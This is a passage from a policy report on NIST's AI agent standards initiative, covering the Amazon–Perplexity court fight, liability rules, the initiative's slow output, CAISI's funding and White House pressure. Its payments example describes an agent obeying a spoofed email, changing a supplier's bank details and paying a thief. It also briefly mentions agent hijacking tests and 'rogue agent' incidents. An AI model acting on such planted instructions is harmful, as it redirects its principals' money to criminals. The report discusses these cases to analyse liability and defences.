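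On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The assistant can't be the intruder either, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI browser.

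This narrow, early-stage ruling addressed whether Amazon was likely to win. A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to a shop from its developer's own servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers negligence.

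They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Such contract claims can succeed. LinkedIn lost an important ruling against the data company hiQ under the hacking law, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon may be able to sue the user.

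On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit went back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the day before, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

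Standards could settle much of the factual dispute. If agents signed their requests in an agreed way, Amazon would know which visits came from Muse, and if they used OAuth instead of passwords, there would be no login details to argue about. But no technical standard can decide whether Amazon has to let agents in. Reliable identification would probably help Amazon at first, since visitors that identify themselves are easier to block. Perplexity's refusal to label its traffic suggests that developers know this, and NIST can't expect them to adopt an identity standard eagerly until they know how websites will use it.

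### When an agent pays the wrong party

Suppose the furniture maker owes the timber merchant $48,000. Its payments agent reads an email that appears to come from the merchant and gives new bank details. The agent updates the merchant's record and sends the money to a thief.

The thief owes the money back but has probably vanished. The furniture maker will usually have to pay the merchant again, unless the merchant was careless too. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered a similar fraud involving two car dealers. A hacker had got into the seller's email account and diverted $736,225 that the buyer owed for 20 vehicles. The court sent the case back for a trial on how far each dealer's carelessness had caused the loss.

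The furniture maker's claim against its bank is weak. Under the state laws on business wire transfers, a bank can normally charge a customer for a payment the customer authorised, and the furniture maker had given its agent that authority. If the order names the merchant but has the thief's account number, the bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number don't match.

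The answer could change if a criminal had stolen the agent's credential and sent the order directly. The bank would then have to show, among other things, that it had used a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. Courts judge this partly by what similar banks and customers generally use. In 2009 thieves took about $589,000 from the account of a Maine construction company, Patco. Its bank asked security questions on every transfer above $1, which gave malware many chances to record the answers. An appeals court ruled in 2012 that the procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. If most banks required proof that a named person had approved the exact transfer, a bank that still accepted a bare password from an agent could lose a similar case. NIST could speed up that change by showing that the stronger method works.

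The agent's supplier may have sold it under a contract that caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees. The furniture maker would have to show that the supplier broke a promise or, if the contract allows negligence claims, that it was negligent.

All these arguments depend on records, and the audit logs described earlier would supply only some of them:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
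| The email as the agent received it | Whether it came from the merchant's real account, which would point to carelessness by the merchant, or from a lookalike address |
| The agent's permissions that day | Whether the furniture maker had let one agent both change bank details and pay |
| The change to the merchant's bank details | Whether a person confirmed it, and how |
| The order to the bank and the bank's checks | Whether the bank followed the agreed procedure |
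| Versions of the model and its instructions | Whether the supplier had changed the agent shortly before |
| The contracts and the supplier's test results | What each company had promised, and what the supplier knew |
| The time when someone noticed, and the call to the bank | Whether the furniture maker acted fast enough to stop or recover the payment |

Now suppose an agreed standard calls for companies to confirm new bank details by phoning a number they already have. If an employee did this, but the thief had redirected the merchant's phone line, the furniture maker can show that it took the precaution experts recommend. It may still have to pay twice, but the merchant will struggle to argue that the furniture maker was careless.

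The same standard would hurt a furniture maker that had adopted it and then switched off the phone check to save time. The merchant's lawyer would present the company's security policy alongside a log proving that nobody called. A company that had never adopted the standard would be slightly better off because it broke no promise, but the merchant could still argue that the precaution was well known and took only a two-minute call. This gives companies a perverse incentive to avoid adopting standards in writing. NIST should therefore keep its recommendations few and practical, because a company that adopts 200 controls and neglects 20 gives its opponent evidence to use against it.

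### What law firms advise

Pillsbury's advice relies very little on law, beyond the point that the initiative isn't binding. The rest is a prediction that NIST's work on agents will influence government purchasing, checks on suppliers and possibly the supervision of regulated firms, as earlier NIST frameworks have. Pillsbury therefore urged clients, especially in finance, to comment before the deadlines in March and April.

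Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) similarly describes the comment period on the concept paper as a chance to influence "future compliance expectations", but it doesn't identify any existing legal duty that the concept paper affects. Both firms' predictions are plausible given what happened with SP 800-171, though neither firm says when it expects its prediction to come true or which regulator would act first. Law firms also earn money by helping clients comment and comply, so they have little reason to play down such documents.

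Ropes & Gray based its advice on a Ninth Circuit ruling. It advises developers to pay attention to whose computer contacts a website and warns that terms of service still count, and both points follow directly from the court's reasoning. It also tells website owners to mention AI agents explicitly in those terms and to back them up with technical barriers. The firm suggests that courts may take a different view as agents become more autonomous. This is a forecast, but the judges left room for it by limiting their ruling to the assistant as it "currently is".

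A business deciding what to do this year will find the legal advice more useful. It should read the terms of the websites its agents visit and check what its own contracts promise. Writing down which security guidance it will follow, and then following it, costs little and would help under almost any of the laws above.

### Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge them in court. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists federal pressure among the reasons Colorado scaled back its AI law. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the Texas act stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the act, he promised in a statement filed with it that if federal law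 does bar states from enforcing AI rules, Texas agencies will act to protect the state's federal funding.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the Texas penalties would disappear, and so would the special role of NIST's profile in helping companies avoid them. Negligence and contract law would probably survive, depending on the wording, and NIST standards would matter there as before. Congress could instead make compliance with a NIST standard a defence nationwide, which would do far more for adoption than anything NIST can do alone.

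By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the AI bills before it. In August, Ropes & Gray saw growing federal and state interest in laws that deal directly with AI agents. Such a law could make NIST's standards binding by citing them, for example by requiring developers to pass a NIST security test before selling an agent. A law that set up separate tests would leave NIST's standards voluntary, and companies might give them less attention.

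The EU's AI Act can also bind a US company with no office in Europe, because it covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. For example, a Chicago recruitment firm might use an agent to rank applicants for a job in Berlin. Recruitment counts as high-risk, so the firm would have to assign competent people to oversee the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the act, which gives the firm more time. Following a NIST standard won't create a legal presumption that the firm complies, since only standards listed by the EU do that, but logs kept to a good American standard could supply much of the evidence it needs.

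## Has the initiative delivered what it promised?

NIST hasn't yet published much that buyers can cite as a standard in contracts. By early December 2026, nearly ten months after the launch, it had published analyses, drafts and blog posts about agents, but no finished guideline on agent security or identity under the initiative's name.

NIST set few deadlines for the initiative. In its launch notice, it promised "research, guidelines, and further deliverables" in the months ahead, and the only new activity with a date was a series of listening sessions starting in April. NIST's web page for the initiative is more specific about each pillar. The table compares the promises in both texts with the results.

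| Pillar | Promised | Published by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | Technical meetings, gap analyses, voluntary guidelines | Analysis of the answers on agent security (May) | A gap analysis and the guidelines |
| Open-source protocols | Work to reduce barriers; NSF funding for open-source projects | Nothing specific to agent protocols | A list of barriers; a named grant |
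| Security and identity research | Identity research; security tests to inform protocol developers and buyers | Summary of the identity comments, two blog posts, results of a hijacking competition | The example identity system; regular test results for current agents |
| All three | Listening sessions leading to "concrete projects" | Call for participants; an official's description of one project (May) | An account of the sessions; results from the project |

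NIST has done the most on research and the least on protocols. The delay on protocols has probably done developers little harm so far, since A2A and MCP both had major releases this year without NIST's help. The missing gap analysis is harder to excuse, because NIST already has hundreds of comments describing what existing standards don't cover, and the analysis doesn't require laboratory work.

### What the launch added

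NIST has published a good deal on agents outside the initiative. The draft taxonomy of attacks, the security control overlays and the guidelines on protecting tokens come from other programmes. NIST announced the taxonomy in November without mentioning the initiative. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

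Which programme the advice came from matters for judging the launch, though not for a company looking for advice. NIST would probably have published most of this material anyway, and even the request for information and the identity concept paper predate the launch.

### The listening sessions

In NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, CAISI invited organisations in health care, financial services and education to apply for virtual workshops in April on what keeps them from adopting AI, and agents in particular. Applicants had to send no more than a page on the obstacles they had met in a common use of AI. CAISI asked about failed projects as well as successful ones, and about the circumstances that made the difference. Places were limited, and CAISI moved the deadline from 20 to 31 March.

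CAISI was sensible to ask about failures, because companies rarely publicise them. The one-page application was also short enough for a small clinic to write. But CAISI mainly sought people who buy, test or install AI systems, so it was unlikely to hear much from patients, pupils or bank customers.

The answers would be most useful if CAISI identified which obstacles a technical standard can remove. For example, a hospital might report that its records system gives an agent either full access or none, and better authorization standards could help. But a bank might report that its lawyers can't work out who would pay for an agent's mistake, which no protocol will settle.

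In May, Stevie Bergman described a project on agents in the same three sectors. According to GovCIO Media, it involves a "community engagement tool" that should support interoperability, but the article doesn't explain what the tool does. Bergman said buyers need to be able to judge "which is best for my use cases". NIST appears to have published nothing since then on what participants said or how far the project has got. It did publish summaries of both written consultations, and a similar summary of the sessions would let a hospital that didn't get a place find out whether others had the same problem.

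### The May workshop and IR 8621

NIST has reported much more fully on its 14 May workshop on AI incidents, which drew more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups. The workshop grew out of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the day, NIST's ITL and CAISI proposed two lines of work. One would update advice on cyber incidents to cover attacks on AI systems. The other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. The programme included a panel on who is responsible for what when an agent is involved, and breakout groups on what works and what breaks. It also covered existing guides, including one from Japan's AI safety institute.

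Ordinary business mistakes don't fit neatly into the division. The online shop's agent that misread a returns policy and paid 300 refunds was not under attack, and it threatened neither national security nor public safety. NIST could still cover such cases, since the slides use the word "particularly", but they are unlikely to come first, even though they may well be the incidents that most companies have.

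NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, at the start of November. It covers how organisations handle incidents now, which guidelines they use, where they are unprepared, and who should do what. NIST lists several areas for future work:

- updating SP 800-61, its guidance on cyber incidents
- new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
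- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying the duties of model developers, deployers and users

Dividing up those duties may be the hardest of these. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent starts cancelling the wrong appointments the day after the model's developer releases an update. The hospital knows which patients lost their appointments, the company that built the agent has the record of its tool calls, and the model's developer knows what the update changed. None of them can explain the failure alone, and they may spend the first day arguing about who leads the investigation unless they have agreed on that beforehand.

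IR 8621 records what participants thought, so it gives the hospital no procedure to follow. NIST took five and a half months to publish it and has not yet published the revision of SP 800-61.

### How long NIST usually takes

The NCCoE's guide to building zero trust systems is a useful comparison for the identity project because it has the same format of example systems built from commercial products, with instructions. The NCCoE settled the project description in October 2020 and published the final guide in June 2025, with drafts along the way. For agent identity, the NCCoE has not yet published even a draft project description. If one appeared this month and the work then took as long, the guide would come out in 2031. The NCCoE should be able to go faster, since the zero trust guide covers 19 example systems and it could start with one for agents.

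The Cybersecurity Framework's AI profile is a more recent case. NIST posted a concept paper before a workshop on 3 April 2025, according to its slides (NIST, 2026). A discussion paper for a session on 28 April 2026 still proposed changes to the profile's contents (NIST, 2026), and the profile remained unfinished in mid-November.

NIST can be quicker when it revises an existing publication. According to NIST's *Incident Response*, it published the first draft of the current SP 800-61 on 3 April 2024 and the final version exactly a year later.

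Companies have moved faster than the initiative. Membership in the Agentic AI Foundation, a rough measure of companies' interest, grew about sixfold in the eight months to mid-August 2026. MCP and A2A both changed enough in the same year to break existing software.

### Too late or too early?

These dates support two opposite criticisms. One is that NIST's standards will arrive too late. While companies wait for the identity guide, they are giving agents permanent keys and employees' passwords, and they will have to pay to undo this later. A guide that describes the protocols of 2026 may also be out of date before NIST finishes it.

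The other is that early standards could lock in immature designs, as Anthropic had warned CAISI. For example, if NIST had published a detailed guide to securing MCP's sessions in February, much of it would have become obsolete in July, when a new release of MCP removed sessions. Worse, if large customers had written the guide into their contracts, suppliers might have had to keep the old design.

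NIST officials accept that pace is a problem. Jesse Dunietz told the May conference that researchers were also studying how to evaluate the evaluation methods themselves. He gave the example of a project that tests deepfake generators against deepfake detectors, which measures both. The same approach works for agents, as the centre's hijacking experiment both tested an agent and showed the weakness of the older attacks. This is a reasonable defence of doing research first, because a standard that requires a bad test gives buyers false confidence, but it is a less convincing reason to delay advice that doesn't depend on a test.

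Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what NIST would standardise. Giving each agent its own short-lived credential was good advice under both versions of MCP, but the format of messages between agents may change next spring. NIST could therefore issue a short guideline on permissions and credentials now and leave message formats to the protocol developers. Its August blog post contains most of the material, but a security manager could more easily get money to implement a numbered NIST guideline than a blog post.

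### Money and staff

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement that accompanied the law set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for CAISI. That $10 million maximum is about half of one percent of NIST's budget.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), says the centre's budget is about one-eighth the size of the British institute's. The two comparisons roughly agree if the one-eighth figure excludes the loan, and both then imply a British budget of about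 $80 million to $90 million.

CAISI's duties have grown faster than its funding. In December 2025 it was recruiting staff to carry out 17 tasks under the AI Action Plan, ExecutiveGov reported. Split evenly, $15 million would provide less than $900,000 per task. Testing new models is also usually more urgent than writing standards for agents. If a company is about to release a model that can break into networks, the centre's few specialists will presumably test it before they write a guideline.

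The shortage may already be affecting CAISI's testing. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since developers choose what to publish. The same article describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent in April by 26 companies, universities and advocacy groups, asks Congress to increase the centre's funding. One of these groups, the think tank IFP, argues that $15 million is not enough for the tasks the Action Plan gives the centre. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimated that a much larger version of the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another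 $67 million to $155 million a year. Most of that proposal concerns catastrophic risks from advanced models, so its figures are a poor guide to the cost of agent standards. A gap analysis or a short guideline would cost much less.

On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more but House rules capped the amount, and that a separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. Congress had passed neither bill by early December. It also hadn't settled funding for fiscal 2027, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

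More money for CAISI would not speed up everything. The identity project belongs to the NCCoE and the overlays belong to other NIST staff, so CAISI's small budget can't explain why either project is slow.

### Could politics colour the technical work?

Foreign companies already had reason to be cautious because the launch notice referred to American "dominance". Leadership changes at the centre have since given Americans reason to be cautious too. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

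The White House has also taken a more direct role. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

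Critics told the AP that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. None of these reports describes an official changing a technical result, but in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In a letter released that month, Senator Budd asked Kratsios and Cairncross about the reported ban and urged them to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

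On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The ban on model assessments still matters for the initiative, because NIST had promised security tests that would help buyers compare agents, and buyers can't compare results that stay inside the government.

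Political pressure is a smaller danger for standards than for tests. If NIST proposed a credential format that favoured one company, engineers from that company's competitors would read the proposal and could vote it down. Outsiders can't check an unpublished test this way. Publishing the methods would help a little, because a university could then run the same test on any model it can buy. But it couldn't test a model before release, when the centre's access is most valuable.
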